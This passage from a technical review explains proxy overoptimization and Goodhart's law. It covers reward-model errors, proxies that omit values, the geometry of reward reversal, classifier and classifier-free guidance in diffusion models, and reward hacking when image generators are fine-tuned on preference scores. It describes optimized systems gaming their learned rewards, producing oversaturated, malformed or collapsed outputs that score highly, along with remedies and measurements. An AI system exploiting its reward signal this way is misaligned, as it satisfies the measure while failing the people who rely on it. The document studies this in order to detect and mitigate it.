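If reward models have light-tailed errors, independence between error and quality would rule out the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the two are not independent. Light-tailed errors can still cause overoptimization if they are larger for some candidates than for others. In one of their examples, the judge makes Gaussian errors on candidates of middling quality and none on the rest. Strict selection then returns middling candidates that the judge overrated, even though its scores are right on average at every level of quality.

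Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze a similar case for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. With few candidates the means matter most, so accuracy improves if correct answers score higher on average. With many candidates the spread matters more, and if wrong answers vary more, accuracy eventually falls to zero. The crossover comes at roughly

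$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the crossover is at about 7 candidates. If they differ by 0.25, it is at about 3,000. The formula is rough and ignores how common correct answers are, but it suggests that small differences between judges can greatly change how many candidates can be searched safely.

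When errors are both heavy-tailed and dependent on the goal, the outcome can be worse than a return to average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and the goal falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful, and they find that heavier tails favor the strong form. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, however, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome will be.

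### Proxies that leave something out

Reversal does not require random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a proxy that perfectly measures some of the things people care about and ignores the others. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four values to sum to at most 100.

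Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement. If it shifts attention evenly, it reaches 5 for each value, which gives the highest possible total, 20. It then continues to about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, a total of 14.1. Increasing the proxy therefore raises the total until all four values are equal, then lowers it to less than it was at the start.

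Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually leads to arbitrarily low utility, whatever the optimization method. People must value more of every attribute, every attribute must use up a shared resource, and the optimizer must push the proxy as high as it will go. For any given level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The result no longer holds if the optimizer has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people can replace the proxy as circumstances change.

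Fooling images fit this model only partly. Classifiers seem to make little use of the overall structure of objects, but a search that starts from noise has no such structure to lose. Borji's distorted photographs fit better because they began as recognizable images.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar negative result and a positive one. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained and some of the available policies are truly better than others.

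### The geometry of a reversal

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account for environments with a finite number of states and actions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the policy's coordinates in a space, and the points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more reward.

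Training resembles a walk through a room. Suppose the proxy increases fastest to the north and the true objective increases fastest 60 degrees east of north. Each metre the walker goes north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true objective. When the walker reaches a wall that runs north-west, each metre along it still adds 0.71 to the proxy but lowers the true objective by 0.26. The true objective falls only because the wall blocks the direct route north. The two directions have not changed, and neither reward contains an extreme value.

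Not every wall has this effect, and a smaller angle between the proxy and the true objective makes a reversal less likely. Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of reward functions in many small environments, such as grids with a goal square. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, so the rate in realistic tasks could differ.

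The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most $\theta$, training should stop once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its value in open space. In the room, $\sin 60°$ is 0.87, so the walker stops at the wall, where the gain drops to 0.71. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it can stop training when continuing would help. If the true objective had pointed 60 degrees *west* of north, sliding along the wall would have been an excellent move, but a walker who knows only the size of the angle can't tell the two cases apart and has to stop in both.

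### The comparison with overfitting

Overfitting often follows the same pattern. At first a model's error falls on both training examples and new ones. Later the training error keeps falling while the error on new examples grows, because the model has begun to fit noise in the training examples. For example, a curve with ten adjustable parameters can pass through ten noisy data points, but it may have to swing wildly between them. Like fooling images, these swings appear where the training data didn't constrain the model.

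Some remedies for overfitting also apply to proxy overoptimization. Developers stop training early or penalize extreme parameter values, and this penalty plays a similar role to the KL penalty.

A much larger model sometimes overfits less than a medium-sized one, because a curve with 10,000 parameters can pass through the same ten points and remain smooth. Searching harder against a fixed judge does not reduce overoptimization in this way. In the example with rare nonsense, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 removes the remaining benefit.

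Overoptimization is also harder to detect than overfitting. Developers can catch overfitting by checking the model against examples with known answers that they set aside. For overoptimization, they need a judge they trust more than the reward model, such as careful human raters, and they must not use that judge's scores in the search. If they try hundreds of settings and keep the one the raters like best, the raters' scores become a proxy too.

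## Why can a classifier guide an image generator without producing nonsense?

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) also used an image classifier's gradient to make pictures, but it produced convincing dogs rather than the static of the earlier fooling images. It combined the gradient with a second network that had learned what photographs look like. That network supplies an estimate of how likely an image is, which the classifier lacks. The protection has limits, which depend on how strongly the classifier's gradient is weighted and how well-behaved the gradient is.

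### Turning noise into a picture

The second network is a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In training, the program mixes a random amount of noise into a photograph, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, it draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ come from the network's estimate. Dhariwal and Nichol mostly used 250 steps for their ImageNet pictures.

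Up to a negative factor, the noise estimate also equals $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, the gradient that gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable among equally noisy photographs. The generator follows this gradient at every step without ever computing $p(x)$.

*Classifier guidance* adds a second direction. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate the label at every stage. At each step the program takes the gradient of the log-probability of the desired label $y$, multiplies it by a scale $s$, and shifts the mean accordingly:

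$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

With $s = 0$ the classifier has no influence.

### What the two directions add up to

By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid y)$ is proportional to $p(x)$ times $p(y \mid x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The left side is the direction a generator of lions would follow, and the right side is the direction guidance gives at $s = 1$. With perfect networks and very small steps, guidance at that scale would therefore draw a fair sample of lion photographs, including the dark and blurry ones, because it is doing ordinary Bayesian conditioning rather than maximizing anything.

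Multiplying the second gradient by $s$ has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$, so the target becomes

$$p_s(x) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^s$$

As $s$ grows, the classifier's factor has more influence, and probability concentrates on the images the classifier is most confident about. In the limit, guidance maximizes that confidence over only the images the generator can produce, whereas the searches that ended in static had no factor $p(x)$ to restrict them.

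For any $s$ between 1 and that limit, the formula describes the target of guidance but not exactly what guidance samples, as *REPA-G* (2026) also notes. The difference arises in the noisy steps, where the classifier's probability is an average over all the clean images that the noise might be hiding. The correct push would raise each clean image's probability to the power $s$ before averaging, but guidance averages first. Suppose every finished picture is either certainly a lion or certainly not. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing, so the target is the same for every positive $s$ and the correct push is the one for $s = 1$. At $s = 10$, guidance pushes ten times as hard as that while the picture could still turn out either way.

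### The same form in reinforcement learning

The KL-penalized objective that developers use in RLHF leads to a target of the same kind. For a policy $\pi$ that produces images $x$ with reward $r(x)$, it can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

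where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The KL divergence on the right is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$, the reference distribution times the exponentiated reward. If the reward is the classifier's log-probability and $\beta = 1/s$, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is $p(y \mid x)^s$, and $\pi^*$ is the target of guidance. A guidance scale of 10 corresponds to a KL penalty of 0.1. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, start from this form too, with a negative loss in place of the reward.

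Guidance steers each picture toward the target $\pi^*$ as it forms, without changing the generator's weights, while reinforcement learning changes the weights and may stop well short of $\pi^*$.

Guidance also has a safeguard that many reward models lack, an upper bound on the reward. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so $Z$ is at most 1. If the rewards under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, however, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference distribution.

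### When nonsense overtakes lions

Some invented numbers show how much work the reference distribution does. Suppose that real lions make up 0.001 of the generator's output and get a classifier confidence of 0.9. Nonsense that the classifier takes for a lion makes up only 0.000001 but gets 0.9999. A search on the classifier's score alone would choose nonsense every time. Under guidance, the ratio of lions to nonsense is

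$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9^s}{0.000001 \times 0.9999^s} = 1000 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.9999}\right)^s$$

| Scale $s$ | Lions : nonsense |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 : 1 |
| 10 | 349 : 1 |
| 66 | about 1 : 1 |
| 100 | 1 : 37 |

Nonsense becomes more common than lions only at about $s = 66$, because each extra unit of $s$ raises the ratio of nonsense to lions by just 11%. Pure static probably makes up a far smaller share of a good generator's output than we assumed for nonsense here. If its share were $10^{-100}$, it would become more common than lions only at a scale of about 2,100.

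The generator's low probability for nonsense and the ceiling on the classifier's confidence both help prevent nonsense. A reward model without such a ceiling would be more dangerous. If it scored nonsense 7 points higher than real lions, then at $\beta = 1$ the nonsense would be favored by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100, which would outweigh the generator's low probability for it.

### What larger scales did in practice

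Dhariwal and Nichol first guided a generator trained without class labels. At a guidance scale of $s = 1$, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like that class to a human viewer. At $s = 10$, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the pictures did show the class (Pembroke Welsh corgis, in their example). Optimizing the proxy harder had improved results on the true objective. Under ideal conditions $s = 1$ should have been enough, so the larger scale probably compensated for errors in the generator and classifier.

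They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained network extracts from generated and real images; a lower FID is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
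|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the generator trained with labels, FID improved and then got worse, while precision kept rising. FID therefore seems to have worsened because the pictures became less varied, though they were still good, even if the change in FID alone looks like overoptimization. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples.

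### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, questioned whether these numbers could be trusted. They pointed out that a guided sampler follows a classifier's gradient, as a common kind of adversarial attack does. FID and the Inception score, another standard measure of quality, also come from a trained image classifier. Guidance might therefore improve the scores partly by fooling the classifier used to compute them. The worry is reasonable, given how often images that fooled one of the twin AlexNets also fooled the other.

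Their alternative needs no separate classifier. During training the program sometimes hides the label, so one network learns to remove noise both with the label $c$ and without it. At sampling time the program combines the two noise estimates:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

With $w = 0$ this is ordinary generation from a label. A larger $w$ moves the picture further in the direction from the unlabelled estimate to the labelled one. In effect the generator acts as its own classifier, because by Bayes' rule the ratio $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$ is proportional to $p(c \mid x)$. This resembles the generative classifier that Nguyen and colleagues hoped might be harder to fool.

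On 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet pictures, a guidance weight of $w = 0.3$ cut FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and raised the Inception score from 82 to 158. At $w = 4$ the Inception score was 421, but FID had risen to 21.5, about three times worse than with no guidance. Strongly guided pictures also had oversaturated colours. Choosing the weight by Inception score alone would have meant using the largest one tested.

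Ho and Salimans concluded that a sampler can raise both grades without following any classifier's gradient. Their result shows that such an improvement is possible without fooling the grader, though ordinary classifier guidance may still get some of its improvement that way. The result changed practice, and Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, call classifier-free guidance the default for generating images from a label or prompt. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives an example of a large gain, in which a guidance weight equivalent to $w = 0.5$ improved the FID of the generator DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27.

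### What strong guidance does to a picture

The theory took longer to catch up. Researchers often assumed that classifier-free guidance samples from $p(x \mid c)^{\omega}\, p(x)^{1-\omega}$, where $\omega = 1 + w$. This is the earlier target $p_s(x)$ in different notation. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that neither of the two common samplers does so. Jiang and Ma then worked out what the deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise along the way, produces instead:

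$$\hat{p}(x) \propto p(x \mid c)^{\omega}\, p(x)^{1-\omega} \exp\left(-\frac{\omega(\omega-1)}{2} \int g^2(t)\, \big\| \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t) \big\|^2 dt \right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the path that leads from noise to the picture $x$, and $g(t)$ depends on how fast the noise changes along it. The last factor, which disappears at $\omega = 1$, lowers the probability of pictures whose path crosses regions where the labelled and unlabelled directions differ greatly. Constant guidance also puts most of its weight on the noisiest steps. When Jiang and Ma spread the weight more evenly, three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced less oversaturated pictures at high guidance strengths.

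Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, use a simplified model to explain the typical look of strongly guided pictures. In the model, the unlabelled pictures form a single Gaussian cloud, and those with a given label form several clouds of the same size and shape, all equally far from the centre of the unlabelled cloud. Guidance of strength $\gamma$ has two effects. It moves each labelled cloud to $\gamma$ times its original distance from that centre, which exaggerates whatever sets that kind of picture apart. It also draws the samples towards the picture the sampler would produce if every number in the starting noise were zero. This concentration has an upper limit, so some variety remains. They found both effects in large pretrained image generators.

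A strongly guided generator therefore usually fails by producing caricatures. Its lions, for example, have manes that are too orange and look much alike, but a person would still recognize them as lions.

### High confidence in the wrong picture

These experiments also differ from the fooling images in how the classifier was trained. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, unlike AlexNet, had trained on noisy pictures. Shen and colleagues studied guiding a generator with an off-the-shelf classifier that lacks this training. At every step, their program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one, passes that estimate to the classifier, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the noisy picture.

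With ResNet-50 as the classifier and "indigo bird" as the target, one run produced the bird and another did not. The classifier's loss ended low in both runs, so a developer could not have identified the failed run from the loss alone.

Shen and colleagues then removed the generator and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background, much like the search that produced the original fooling images. ResNet-50's gradient produced unrecognizable patterns, while the noise-trained classifier's gradient produced pictures that resembled the target, a rooster or a goldfinch. These are only two examples, but they suggest that training on noise provides some of the protection by itself.

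Random noise helps a classifier guide an image generator without producing nonsense because it smooths the classifier's score, drowning out very fine patterns that could otherwise raise it. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss never exceeds $C$ in size, averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ limits its slope to $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. The limit is about $0.8C$ at $\sigma = 1$ and ten times as high at $\sigma = 0.1$, so the guarantee weakens as the picture becomes cleaner.

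A classifier can have accurate probabilities and inaccurate gradients. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) constructs a classifier whose probabilities are correct except for a ripple of roughly $\sin(nx)/n$. As $n$ grows, the ripple gets lower and narrower, so its slope stays the same. Between $n = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the error in the probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the error in the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a slightly taller ripple, the probabilities still improved, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300. In both cases, the versions with larger $n$ would have scored better on a test of the classifier's labels.

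They also prove that a small error in the classifier's probabilities does guarantee a small error in its gradient if the classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities. However, making the probability error 100 times smaller makes the guaranteed limit on the gradient error only about 10 times smaller. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions for this result.

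According to *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), guidance by a classifier without this kind of training typically produces a coherent image that the classifier assigns to the target class even though it doesn't show that class. They suspect this happens because the generator keeps the sample near real photographs while the classifier's gradient moves it to the nearest region with the target label, and adversarial examples often lie very close to real photographs.

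This is the main gap in the protection a reference distribution gives. Static is extremely improbable under a good generator, but a picture of a dog with a faint added pattern may be almost as probable as any other picture of a dog. If such pictures were a tenth as common as the lions in the earlier example, with the same confidence of 0.9999, they would overtake the lions at about $s = 22$ instead of 66.

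Developers can reduce the problem without retraining the classifier. Shen and colleagues ran the classifier on ten altered copies of each estimate, such as shifted, resized or recoloured versions, and averaged the gradients, so that a pattern tied to exact pixels no longer raised the score. Together with a better choice of step size, this raised agreement with text prompts to 27.7 on a CLIP-based scale, compared with 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier methods. They guided with one version of CLIP and graded with another to avoid giving high scores to images that merely exploited the first version's errors. This is a sensible precaution, although related networks often share errors. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't remove the problem entirely without training.

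In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) averaged the gradient over successive steps instead. They used small photographs of celebrities and a classifier that labels faces as female or not. Without stabilization, an ordinary classifier pushed the process too far off course to produce any usable samples. When they averaged the gradient and gave the classifier estimates of the finished picture, it did slightly better than a classifier trained on noisy images.

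Their measurements also come close to showing an overoptimization curve. With the noise-trained classifier, the distance between the guided pictures and real photographs of the target class shrank until the scale reached about 40 and then grew, while the classifier kept recognizing the target class in the results. This distance is a form of FID, which relies on a trained network rather than human judgement. On larger portraits, the averaged version reached over 99% accuracy as measured by the classifier itself, though Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as only "slightly altered".

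### Guidance by an adversarially robust classifier

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, tried to improve the classifier's gradients themselves. They relied on Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy. Ordinary training therefore does not ensure that the gradients are meaningful.

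Adversarial training constrains a classifier's gradients. Kawar and colleagues altered each noisy training picture in up to seven small steps along the gradient to make the classifier err, stopping as soon as it did. They then trained the classifier to give the altered picture its correct label. Because these changes follow the gradient, a misleading gradient now affects the loss. Classifiers trained this way tend to have *perceptually aligned gradients*, meaning that following the gradient towards a class adds features people associate with that class.

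Kawar and colleagues guided the same label-trained generator with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier and with their own, on 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet pictures:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with either classifier produced most of the improvement in FID, and robustness added little. Each classifier ran at its own best guidance scale, 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the robust one. A larger scale by itself raises precision and lowers recall, so part of the difference between the classifiers may come from stronger guidance rather than a better gradient.

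Their survey is more informative because it doesn't depend on a trained network. People compared 200 pairs of pictures, each made from the same label and starting noise, and chose the picture that was more realistic and closer to its description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier's picture, 32.4% favored the ordinary one's, and the rest favored neither. Counted by pairs, the robust classifier won 61.5% and lost 31.5%, which is a real but moderate preference. Kawar and colleagues also show a few examples in which the ordinary classifier led to the better picture, mostly because of its lighting, colour saturation or focus.

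Classifier-free guidance has since become the norm, but developers still use robust classifiers when they want to steer the generator with a separate model. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains its guidance classifier on adversarial examples for the reasons Kawar and colleagues gave.

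## What happens when an image or video generator is trained on a learned preference score?

A generator trained on a learned preference score usually makes better pictures at first. If training continues, the score keeps rising while the pictures become garish, malformed or nearly identical. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports early improvement followed by a collapse to very similar high-scoring images.

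Guidance leaves the generator's weights fixed, so its estimate of what photographs look like counteracts the classifier's push equally well for every picture. Training on a reward changes those weights. Thousands of small updates accumulate, and they alter the same network that produces this estimate.

The effects also spread to other prompts. When Clark and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on the names of 45 animals, the new style appeared in pictures of other subjects. After a larger run, the generator sometimes drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

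The usual scoring models are closely related to models that search has already found ways to exploit. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's comparisons of pairs of generated images. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10, is a small network on top of CLIP. ImageReward builds on BLIP.

### Two ways to train on a score

A generated picture is the result of a long calculation that uses the generator's weights at every denoising step. If the reward model is differentiable, a program can work out how a small change in each weight would affect the finished picture, and through it the score:

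$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(x_0(\theta, c, x_T),\, c\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $c$ the prompt, $x_T$ the starting noise and $x_0$ the finished picture. DRaFT (Clark et al.) and AlignProp both follow this gradient. ReFL instead stops at a random late step and scores the network's prediction of the finished picture. Training on HPSv2 raised the score from 0.270 to 0.347 when the gradient was traced through only the last denoising step, but only to 0.303 when it was traced through all 50, because gradients tend to explode over long chains.

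Policy-gradient methods, such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO, treat each denoising step as an action. The program generates pictures with some randomness, scores them, and makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{k-1} \mid x_k, c)\Big]$$

$R$ is the score of the finished picture and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score in the batch. This requires only the scores, so it also works with rewards that have no useful gradient, such as the size of a compressed image file. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that developers must first train a differentiable model of such a reward to use it with a gradient method. The learned model can then replace accurate feedback.

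### Does access to the gradient make hacking worse?

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that using the reward's gradient worsens over-optimization, and a survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), lists over-optimization among the risks of differentiable rewards. The idea is plausible because gradient ascent fooled AlexNet far more easily than randomly mutating pixels did. DRaFT also maximized the aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO, but reaching high scores sooner is different from doing more damage at a given score.

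Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *ReDiF*. They trained a "student" generator to produce in 5 or 8 steps what its "teacher" produces in 50 or 256, and rewarded it for similarity to the teacher's picture, as measured by pretrained networks such as CLIP. Both methods had the same reward, starting weights and training budget. Policy gradients gave a better (lower) FID in all four comparisons: 18.84 against 21.72 and 18.60 against 19.76 on small ImageNet pictures, and 27.42 against 31.82 and 26.36 against 29.56 with Stable Diffusion.

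This only weakly supports the hypothesis. The ImageNet gaps are close to the variation between repeated runs. The gradient runs also used a deterministic sampler and traced only part of the chain, and the reward was not a preference score. Policy gradients may simply have learned more within the budget. They also produced structured artifacts, which appeared by epoch 35 when Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended a policy-gradient run from 20 epochs to 50.

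He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show how much policy gradients can damage image quality even without using the reward's gradient. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on two rewards. The OCR reward checked whether software could read the requested text in the image, and GenEval checked for the right objects, numbers and positions. They measured quality with HPSv3, a preference model not used in training.

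| Reward and penalty | Target score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (OCR / GenEval) | 0.58 / 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| OCR, ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

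Gradient access therefore makes hacking faster but isn't necessary for it. To find out whether it also makes hacking worse, researchers would have to compare the two methods at equal reward.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the KL penalty slowed training, but that runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards. The ordinary KL rows in the table are consistent with this, because those runs kept their quality but also gained less reward.

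GARDO's results fit it less well. On GenEval, GARDO matched the unpenalized run's score with much less loss of quality. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose target score is highest relative to their scores from two other reward models. It also rewards variety and periodically updates the reference model. So the loss of quality at a given reward can vary, and it depends partly on which pictures the penalty applies to.

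### Why variety disappears

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that maximizing expected reward itself causes the collapse to near-identical images, whereas Clark and colleagues regard it as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. For example, if one picture of a lion scores 9.1 and a thousand others score 9.0, a generator that fully maximizes the average score will produce only the first, even if the scores are exactly right.

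This explains why the generator still collapsed when Clark and colleagues tried to prevent it by randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training. The generator was still maximizing a reward, only a slightly different one. Shrinking the weight changes after training, which moves the generator partway back to its original state, worked better. But the proof concerns lost variety and doesn't explain errors such as a lion with five legs, which a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer.

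### What hacked pictures look like

Hong and colleagues studied such errors in Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from a sequence of tokens. They trained it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, using four rewards: HPS, which predicts human preference; GDino, an object detector; ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and GDino together.

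Each reward changed the images differently. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate content, and most quality measures collapsed soon after step 1,200. GDino and ORM led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre and little else. Combining HPS with GDino helped somewhat, but the colours remained unrealistic.

Training on each of the four rewards also produced malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models detect such faults, using 202 pairs of pictures in which one picture had artifacts and the other didn't. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is close to chance. The aesthetic predictor scored the faulty picture higher in more than half of the pairs. GDino and ORM gave equal scores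 to about 70% of the pairs. ImageReward did best of the existing models, scoring the clean picture higher 68% of the time.

ArtifactReward, a proposed remedy, asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. A program refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward chose correctly in 80% of the pairs, and adding it to training improved realism with every reward tested.

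GPT-4o's ratings of realism do not show a steady decline. For the smaller Janus-Pro, training on HPS raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.576. For the larger one, HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, but training on both rewards raised it to 0.661. Training on a flawed reward can therefore improve a weak generator and harm a better one. These ratings come from a model, not people, and ArtifactReward still scores the wrong picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a longer search might exploit it too.

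### Reward hacking as an adversarial attack

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare a hacked generator to an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image to mislead a classifier. If a high score depends on a delicate pattern, another tiny change should destroy it. They therefore measure the *sharpness* of the reward, the drop in score after the worst small change $\epsilon$ to the picture:

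$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon)\Big]$$

Suppose two pictures both score 0.35. The worst change of size $\rho$ lowers one score to 0.34 and the other to 0.20, so their sharpness values are 0.01 and 0.15. Kim and Sim estimate the worst change with a single step down the reward's gradient.

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on HPSv2, two other preference scores, PickScore and ImageReward, tended to fall as sharpness rose, with correlations of −0.802 and −0.669 respectively. Sharpness and the scores all change as training proceeds, so the correlations don't show that sharpness causes the decline.

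Their method, RSA-FT, tests the causal idea more directly by training on a flattened reward:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r\big(x_0(\theta) + \delta,\, c\big)\Big]$$

At each update, the program shifts the finished picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score most and uses the gradient at the shifted picture. It does the same with the generator's weights. Narrow spikes in the score therefore have little effect on training, while scores that stay high under these small shifts still influence it. The reward model needs no retraining, whereas Kawar and colleagues trained a robust classifier for guidance.

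| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone shows mild reward hacking, since HPS, the training reward, rose while PickScore fell. With RSA-FT, all three scores rose, but HPS rose much further than it did without RSA-FT, so some of the benefit probably comes from more effective optimization. ReFL improved all three scores on its own and gained much less from RSA-FT.

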